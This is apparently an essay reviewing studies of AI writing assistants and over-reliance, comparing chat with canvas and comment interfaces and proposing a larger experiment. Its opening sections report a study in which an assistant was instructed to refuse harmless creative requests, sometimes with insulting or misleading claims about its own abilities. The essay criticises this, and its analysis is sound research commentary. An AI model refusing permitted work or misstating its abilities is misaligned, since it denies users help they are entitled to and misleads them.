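People can get around an assistant that only asks questions, as some students did when they turned Socratic questions into copied text. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) therefore propose that an assistant should sometimes refuse a creative writer outright, even when the request is harmless. They hope the interruption will make the writer consider whether she needs AI for the task or would do better with her own experience, a book or another person.

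The researchers tested how 22 creative writers aged 20 to 33 reacted to an assistant that refuses requests. Each writer brought three requests from work in progress, one each for planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing. In an ordinary chat window, GPT-4o first answered the requests normally. The researchers then instructed it to refuse them, and each writer read at least 18 refusals in tones ranging from apologetic to romantic to insulting. In some cases, the assistant asked about the writer's motives before refusing. When it refused, it explained why asking an AI was inappropriate and what an AI lacks, then suggested three other activities, such as visiting a café or keeping a journal.

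Some refusals had the intended effect. One writer had been ready "to just modify what the AI might give" but decided to look for other people's experiences first, to make the story more realistic. Another had wanted new ideas from the AI but decided to think more about existing material instead. Writers were generally more open to refusals of creative requests than to refusals to look up facts or correct grammar.

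They disagreed about almost everything else. One would have welcomed a refusal "for any creative process". Another thought that a refusal at the beginning, when ideas are unclear, could make people give up. A third objected to refusals when the writer already knows what to say and only wants help saying it. Some found the insulting tone motivating, while others found even the milder explanations "scolding". The same person could also want different treatment for different pieces of writing, so no simple rule could determine when an assistant should refuse.

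The study shows that refusals can prompt reflection, but not that they reduce over-reliance. The writers wrote nothing during the sessions, and the researchers did not measure whether they later used AI less or wrote better stories. The writers knew that refusals were coming and spent two to three hours discussing them, which would make most people reflect on how they use AI. They had also already seen the assistant's normal answers to the same requests, so they lost nothing when it refused. A writer who needed help to meet a deadline might switch to another assistant instead of reflecting.

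A refusal also overrides what the writer asked for. Whether she relies too much on the assistant depends on what she wants from the story, and the assistant usually lacks that information. The novelist who wants a serviceable blurb and a free afternoon would get neither. The beginner who has never finished a story might abandon this one too, which would leave his daughter without a story to read. Qin, Fan and Zhu recognise the risk of reactance, in which people push back because they feel they are losing control.

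Some of the refusals were also misleading. One included the claim that an AI lacks the experience needed for "an intricate and meaningful story that feels truly alive", although the same model had already answered the request normally. The instructions had the model present this as a fact about its abilities, though it may be defensible as an opinion about literature. If writers reconsider only because they believe such claims, the effect will probably fade as models improve. A more honest refusal would include an acknowledgment that the model could write the outline, along with reasons the writer might prefer to do it herself.

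Much of the objection disappears if the writer sets the rule. Qin, Fan and Zhu suggest letting writers customise when and how an assistant refuses, and Joshi and Vogel suggest that people could switch on the obstacles themselves, as with apps that lock a phone for an hour. If the hobbyist had told the assistant last week not to write her dialogue, it would be following her instructions when it refused. But this would mainly help writers who already worry about relying too much on the assistant, and would do little for someone who hasn't noticed that most of her plots come from it.

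The assistant in the news-article experiment used a milder form of refusal. It turned down keywords, asked for a rough draft and then helped improve it. The hobbyist would have to write a hundred clumsy words about her mechanic before getting any help. She would still not get what she first asked for, but the assistant would work from her own description of the mechanic.

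## Whether the chat interface is the cause

The chat window cannot fully explain over-reliance, but it could contribute. It presents finished prose separately from the story draft, which may encourage writers to accept that prose as it is.

Researchers usually test this by comparing chat with an interface they have built themselves. To conclude that chat makes writers rely more on the assistant, they need three premises:

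- Writers rely more on the assistant in chat than in the other interface.
- The study's measure tracks reliance and not something else, such as enjoyment.
- Nothing else that could affect reliance differed between the two conditions.

If all of these conditions hold, the interface caused the difference. Calling that difference over-reliance would also require evidence that the writers lost something. The node-graph study by Sood and colleagues recorded a complaint about chat but did not measure how much anyone took from it. Several larger comparisons come closer to measuring this.

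### Immersion and effort

In *PromptCanvas*, Amin, Kühle and colleagues (2025) compared chat with a canvas of widgets. Each widget controls one aspect of a text, such as its tone or a character's name, and the writer can type in a value or choose from the model's suggestions. When she presses a button, the model rewrites the text to fit all the widgets. The hobbyist with the bus depot could change her mechanic's temperament from "slightly frightening" to "funny" in one widget without changing the others.

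Eighteen people tried both interfaces in random order. Seven had written stories before, and one was a professional writer. With each interface, they had five minutes to write an email or letter and ten to write a short story. Both interfaces used GPT-4o to generate text.

| | Canvas | Chat | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Support Index (out of 100) | 82.1 | 61.7 | 0.005 |
| Immersion (out of 20) | 14.6 | 10.0 | 0.01 |
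| Exploration (out of 20) | 16.8 | 11.8 | 0.02 |
| Mental demand | 1.89 | 3.06 | 0.02 |
| Frustration | 1.28 | 2.17 | 0.03 |
| Prompts sent | 4.0 | 11.1 | < 0.001 |

People rated each interface after finishing both pieces, so the ratings do not separate the story from the email.

Chat users felt less immersed and worked harder. If chat made writing too easy, they should have found the task undemanding, since they could type one line and accept the reply. Participants mostly complained about friction. One said they had to explain every change to the chat assistant in words, and another said it dropped earlier passages when it regenerated the text. Friction might eventually lead tired writers to accept drafts they dislike, but the study did not measure that.

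The number of prompts is no better as a measure of reliance, because a person who sends eleven prompts may be rejecting ten drafts. The canvas also replaced some prompts with widgets. Participants created an average of 8 widgets for the email and 13.5 for the story.

Amin and colleagues did not measure how much of the wording or how many of the ideas came from the model, but their interviews suggest that the canvas supplied many ideas. One participant, P14, was writing about robots and had thought only of a future in which AI controls society. When a widget suggested that AI might interfere in national politics, P14 added the idea, saying "I couldn't think of it if the widgets didn't suggest this". P6 liked the suggestions because "I don't need to think on my own, I can look there and compare", a remark that fits the complaint that chat takes over, though P6 was describing the canvas. The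 canvas's higher exploration score may therefore partly reflect more ideas from the model, and participants may have relied on the model more when using the canvas than when using chat.

In *Vistoria*, a different canvas was also more immersive than chat but much more demanding. Twelve writers continued a given opening into a story of 300 to 500 words, with 20 minutes to develop ideas and 20 to refine the draft. In one condition they used a text editor next to a GPT-4o chat panel. In the other they used Vistoria, which turns notes, sketches and pictures into cards that pair an image with a passage of the story. Writers can circle part of a card to develop it, or combine pieces of several cards into a new one.

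Writers reported more immersion with Vistoria than with chat (averaging 4.92 versus 2.75 on a seven-point scale, p < 0.001), but also more mental demand (5.16 versus 3.17 on the same scale, p < 0.001). They had to learn the new operations and switch between pictures and text. Some also said they had to give Vistoria more of their own ideas before it produced anything useful, whereas GPT-4o could produce a long passage immediately.

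So chat was more mentally demanding than one canvas and less demanding than another. Mental demand evidently depends on the tools being compared, and researchers can count it for or against a tool. Amin and colleagues count the lower demand of their canvas as a benefit. The study of a third tool, AnchoredAI, found higher demand than in chat and described it as a "desirable difficulty", psychologists' term for an obstacle that makes people process material more deeply. Each interpretation may be right for its own tool, but if both more and less effort can count against chat, effort cannot show whether writers relied on chat too much.

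Immersion scores are just as ambiguous, since writers can also be absorbed in the assistant's suggestions. Ownership is more relevant, and most of the Vistoria writers said in interviews that they felt more ownership with the canvas than with chat. One called the chat output "someone else's work". The paper describes these remarks as exploratory because the study did not measure ownership with a scale. The canvas could also narrow a writer's ideas. One participant said that once a picture appeared, "it fixes my imagination in a certain way", and that plain text left more possibilities open.

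### What people pasted

*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about reliance because it draws on logs of what people did. In the study, 22 university students revised essays in Microsoft Word. The AI's feedback appeared in a chat panel in one condition and as short anchored comments in the margin in the other. The students used each interface for two eight-minute tasks, correcting grammar and style in one essay and improving the structure of another.

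| | Anchored comments | Chat | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, grammar and style | 35 | 199 | < 0.001 |
| Words per paste, structure | 69 | 186 | < 0.001 |
| Share of essay changed, grammar and style | 6.8% | 22.5% | 0.001 |
| Felt like the main contributor | 4.0 | 2.3 | < 0.001 |
| Felt in control | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.016 |
| Mental demand | 80.7 | 51.8 | < 0.001 |
| Effort | 73.0 | 41.4 | < 0.001 |

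The difference in pasting between chat and comments is very large (d = 1.55 for grammar and style). One student described pasting the whole revised essay from chat and reading it over, "like, yeah that looks good to me". With the comments, the same student had to think about which changes to apply.

However, the average chat reply was 302 words long, while the average comment was only 29. A student can't paste 199 words from a 29-word comment, so the gap in length would have produced much of the difference in words pasted, whatever the students wanted to do. The number of times students pasted something did not differ significantly between chat and comments.

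The share of the essay that changed is a fairer measure, because a student could have acted on every comment. For grammar and style, chat led to more than three times as much change, often in sentences that did not need correcting. A fiction writer who asks for help with her commas and pastes in the result may not notice that a mechanic in her story now speaks more politely. For structure, though, the share did not differ significantly between the interfaces (p = 0.33).

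The students were not clearly over-reliant. They were working under time pressure to revise average exam essays written by other people, so pasting in a corrected version may have been sensible. Lou and colleagues state that the revisions were of comparable quality but report no quality ratings, so readers can't tell whether the students who pasted more produced worse essays.

#### Whether the length of the reply is part of the interface

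Short replies are arguably part of what makes a comment interface work. A margin has little room, so designers write short comments for it, while a chat window encourages long answers. A company deciding whether to replace its chat panel with comments would want to know the combined effect of the format and the shorter replies, and AnchoredAI is reasonable evidence of that effect.

To find out whether the chat interface itself causes over-reliance, researchers would have to compare chat with margin comments, using replies of the same length and kind. A chat assistant can also give 29-word hints, and several of the assistants that asked questions instead of writing did something close to that without leaving the page. If short hints in chat worked as well as short comments in the margin, the company could keep its chat panel and change the model's instructions.

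### Chat with and without a page to write on

Writers who have only a chat window must put their own sentences in the message box. In *Beyond chat*, Ocampo, Bown and Grace tested whether this matters. In 2023, they asked 23 visitors at a museum in Sydney to write a short science-fiction story with GPT-3.5. Twelve had only a chat window. The other 11 had a chat window and a shared editor, where both they and the model could write.

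People with only chat agreed more strongly that the AI had done most of the work, and less strongly that the story contained their own words. One of them compared the process to "giving the recipe of a cake to someone and letting it do it", and felt no real satisfaction with the result. People with the editor more often wrote something themselves and then asked the model to improve it. None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with groups this small.

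If a larger study confirmed the pattern, the problem would seem to be the lack of a document to write in, since both groups had chat. This matters for PromptCanvas, whose canvas included a text editor while its chat version displayed only messages. Participants may have liked the canvas partly because they could click into the text and add a sentence. Vistoria and AnchoredAI make fairer comparisons in this respect, because their chat users also had a document to work in.

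Giving people a shared editor does not ensure that they do the writing themselves. In a follow-up study, 25 people used an improved version of the editor, and two of them said both that the AI had done most of the work and that the editor made no difference. A participant in the first study wrote a simple story in the editor, asked the model for more advanced language, and found that the style "no longer feels like mine". Ocampo and colleagues did not include a chat comparison, so the follow-up cannot show how many people would have written less without the editor.

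### One assistant with three appearances

Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, came closest to changing only how an assistant looks. They built three versions of a story-writing tool with nearly identical functions. In each, the writer worked in a text editor and could ask GPT-3.5 Turbo to add a paragraph to the end of the story.

The agent-like version, Wordsworth, had a chat panel with a robot icon, and its text appeared letter by letter as if someone were typing. The tool-like version, Autowrite, had menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity. The third version, Magic Quill, had a single button with a sparkling quill. Autowrite's menus and sliders did nothing, because the researchers wanted all three versions to produce the same kind of text.

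The researchers randomly assigned 18 writers, half of them professionals, six to each of three versions. Everyone wrote for 15 minutes and then gave an interview. The sliders in Autowrite had no effect, but several of its users treated them as an important source of control. One said that being able to adjust the parameters made a user more confident. Another noticed halfway through that the sliders "didn't really seem to make much difference".

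The paper's title comes from a participant's story about ready-made pancake batter in the 1950s. People supposedly felt that using it was cheating until advertisers told them to add an egg. The sliders may similarly have made using the model feel less like cheating to some writers. This is a serious problem for studies that measure control with ratings, because a canvas full of widgets could make people feel more in control even if they relied on the model as much as in chat.

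Carrera and colleagues also concluded that the chat-like version made writers care more about who contributed the ideas than about who wrote the sentences. The evidence for this is weak. Of the four participants they quote on this point, P16 used Autowrite, according to the paper's table of participants. Two others, P11 and P13, were not professional writers, and the non-professionals in this study tended to value ideas over style anyway. P18, a professional novelist who did use the chat-like version, was bothered by the sentences the AI put into the text.

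Interviews like these can show what writers mean by control and ownership, and that a fake slider is enough to make at least one person feel in control, but they do not establish that chat makes people rely more on an assistant. The researchers did not count how much AI text each person kept, and each writer used only one version, so no writer could compare versions directly. With six people per version, a few unusual writers could account for any difference.

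Wordsworth also offered very little conversation. Its chat replies were scripted, it could not change the style of a passage on request, and writers could get the next paragraph by clicking a button. Making the three versions equivalent meant removing most of what people do in chat, such as asking for a funnier version and then a sadder one. If chat encourages reliance by leading writers to hand over a little more each time during a long exchange, this study could not have detected it.

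### Other differences between the conditions

A confound is a second difference between two conditions that could explain the result. The comparisons with chat contain quite a few.

In most of these studies, the researchers designed the alternative to chat and used chat as the baseline, so they had more reason to refine their own tool than the chat version. Participants may also have guessed which one the researchers hoped they would prefer. In the PromptCanvas study, several participants called chat the "static UI" and the canvas the "dynamic" one. These are the researchers' own terms, and "static" sounds unfavourable. Carrera and colleagues built all three of the versions they compared, so they had less reason to favour one.

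A chat user starts with an empty message box. The node graph that Sood and colleagues tested came with a template for the task, and PromptCanvas users could press a button to get up to four suggested widgets. Such help makes it easier to start, but researchers could offer it in chat too, as a list of suggested questions above the box.

Amin and colleagues showed participants a video about writing with PromptCanvas, which they could rewatch. For chat, participants could ask questions if anything was unclear. Writers in the Vistoria study had a written guide, a video and time to practise. People need instructions for an unfamiliar tool, but a video also demonstrates a way of working, such as changing one aspect of a story at a time. Someone who had just watched a video about careful prompting might write differently in chat too.

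Both versions used the same model, GPT-4o, but may have given it different instructions. When a writer applied her widgets, PromptCanvas instructed the model to keep the text coherent and preserve its meaning, voice and tone. Amin and colleagues describe no such instructions for the chat version. If there were none, that difference alone could explain why chat sometimes cut people's earlier text.

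People often enjoy a new tool because it is new. Ten of the PromptCanvas participants later used an improved version for two weeks and gave it a creativity support score of 79.7, close to the 82.1 from the laboratory. Their immersion score averaged 12.9, compared with 14.6 for the full group in the laboratory. Enthusiasm for the canvas therefore seems to have lasted reasonably well, but the tool had been improved in the meantime, and nobody rated chat again after two weeks.

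Habits also affect how people use an interface. In *Conversations in Space* (Amin, Adatepe and colleagues, 2026), 24 people used an assistant that offered chat and canvas views of the same conversation. Over five days of everyday tasks, mostly not fiction, they kept using chat to continue the conversation and used the canvas mainly to navigate it. One participant said, "I never ended up using the canvas due to force of habits."

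A writer who has spent years asking ChatGPT for complete drafts may do the same whenever she sees a message box. She would then rely more on the assistant in chat out of habit rather than because of the layout, and the difference might disappear once she had used a canvas for as long. Familiarity can also make chat seem easier by comparison, since some of the extra effort of using Vistoria came from learning how it works.

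Other weaknesses apply equally to both conditions, so they are not strictly confounds, but they limit how far the results apply to people writing fiction today. Sood and colleagues used a small model, Carrera and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and even GPT-4o is now well behind the best models. Writers have less reason to rewrite a paragraph that is better than their own than one that is dull, so newer models could increase pasting in every interface and make the differences between interfaces larger or smaller.

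Short, timed tasks reward people for finishing quickly. One PromptCanvas participant thought chat was good for a timed test but the canvas was better when there was time to explore, so the ten-minute limit may have made the canvas look worse than it would at home. Many participants were also paid volunteers writing on set topics. Someone who receives €15 for a 90-minute session has little reason to care who came up with the ideas in the story.

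### Displacement without a chat window

An assistant can displace a writer's ideas without a chat interface. In *Reactive Writers*, by Bhat and colleagues, inline suggestions changed which topics people wrote about, even in the sentences they typed themselves. PromptCanvas had a similar effect on one participant's robot story, although the participant (P14) was delighted with the result.

Chat could still be a cause, because several interfaces could each increase reliance, and chat could do so more than the others. But inline suggestions influence the text too, even though they leave no history, which counts against explanations based on features that only chat has, such as its linear history. A simpler explanation is that all these tools can show a writer a usable idea before she has thought of one herself. The effects of changing only the assistant's behaviour are consistent with this.

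The layout may matter more for what the writer does next. A writer who can see earlier versions side by side might compare them and think of another, whereas in chat it is easiest to continue from the latest one. Chat could plausibly increase reliance this way, but none of these studies tested this effect separately from the kind of help the assistant gave.

### An experiment that separates the interface from the help

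Researchers could separate the two with a 2×2 design, in which they vary the interface and the kind of help independently.

| | Full passages | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat** | A finished paragraph appears below the writer's message | A question or a one-line idea appears below the writer's message |
| **Canvas** | A finished paragraph appears as a card next to earlier versions | A question or a one-line idea appears as a card next to earlier ones |

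Each participant would write one short story in each of the four conditions, on different days. The researchers would vary the order of the conditions and pair them with different story premises. The chat and canvas interfaces would use the same model, hidden instructions and maximum reply length. Both would have the same text editor beside them, and neither would offer templates or unrequested suggestions. Participants would get equally long tutorials and write a practice story with each interface. Ideally, a team that had not designed either interface would run the sessions.

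The writers should already write fiction and have at least an hour for each story. They could choose the story's direction themselves, because a person who cares how it turns out has a reason to resist suggestions that do not fit.

The main measure should be writers' behavior, since fake sliders can raise their ratings of control. The researchers could list the plot events, character traits and setting details in each finished story, then check the log to see which ones the assistant introduced, leaving out anything the writer had typed first. Counting pasted words would not work, because a writer given hints has almost nothing to paste.

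People who did not know which condition a story came from would do the matching. They would then subtract a baseline taken from stories that other people wrote from the same premise without AI.

The researchers would have to preregister this measure, meaning that they publish it and their planned analysis before collecting data. Otherwise, they could choose the main measure after seeing the results and make a case for either interface. In Vistoria, for example, six of the 12 ratings differed significantly between the conditions. The canvas scored better on expressiveness, immersion and collaboration, while chat scored better on mental demand, physical demand and frustration.

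If writers took a larger share of their stories from the assistant in chat than on the canvas, both when it offered full passages and when it offered hints, that would be good evidence that chat itself increases reliance, at least compared with this canvas. If the share depended on the kind of help and hardly at all on the interface, designers could keep the chat window and change the replies. The interface might also matter only with full passages, because writers given a hint still do most of the work themselves in either interface.

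None of these results alone would show over-reliance. To test for it, the researchers could ask participants before each session what they wanted from the story, and have them write a fifth story without the assistant. If the writers who took the most from the assistant met their own aims less well with it than without it, that would support the complaint about the chat interface.

#### How many writers it would take

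The number of participants depends on the size of the effect the researchers want to detect. When each person works in both conditions, a good approximation is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 7.85 / d²

Here, n is the number of people and d is the average difference between a person's two results, divided by the spread of those differences. The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

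To reliably detect an effect of 0.3, which is modest but probably worth knowing about, the study needs 7.85 / 0.09, or about 87 people. With eight people, as in the node-graph study, the smallest effect it could reliably detect is the square root of 7.85 / 8, or about 1. The true figure is a little higher because the formula gives slight underestimates for very small samples. The Vistoria study, with 12 people, could reliably detect effects of about 0.8 or larger, and the PromptCanvas study, with 18, effects of about 0.7 or larger.

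Small studies can find significant differences, as these did, but they tend to overestimate the size of those differences, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance. The 20-point advantage of PromptCanvas in creativity support may well shrink in a larger study, even if the canvas really is better.

Testing whether the layout matters more with full passages than with hints takes even more people. Suppose chat increases reliance by 0.3 with full passages and not at all with hints. To detect this contrast, researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own random variation. If each person's four stories vary about equally and independently after accounting for differences between writers, the study needs twice as many people, or about 175. At four stories each, researchers would have to code 700 stories by hand, not counting the ones written alone.

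A large sample would also make a negative result useful. If 87 people showed an average difference of zero between chat and canvas, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.2 in each direction, which would rule out all but a small effect. With eight people, it would extend more than 0.8 in each direction, so chat could still have a large effect.
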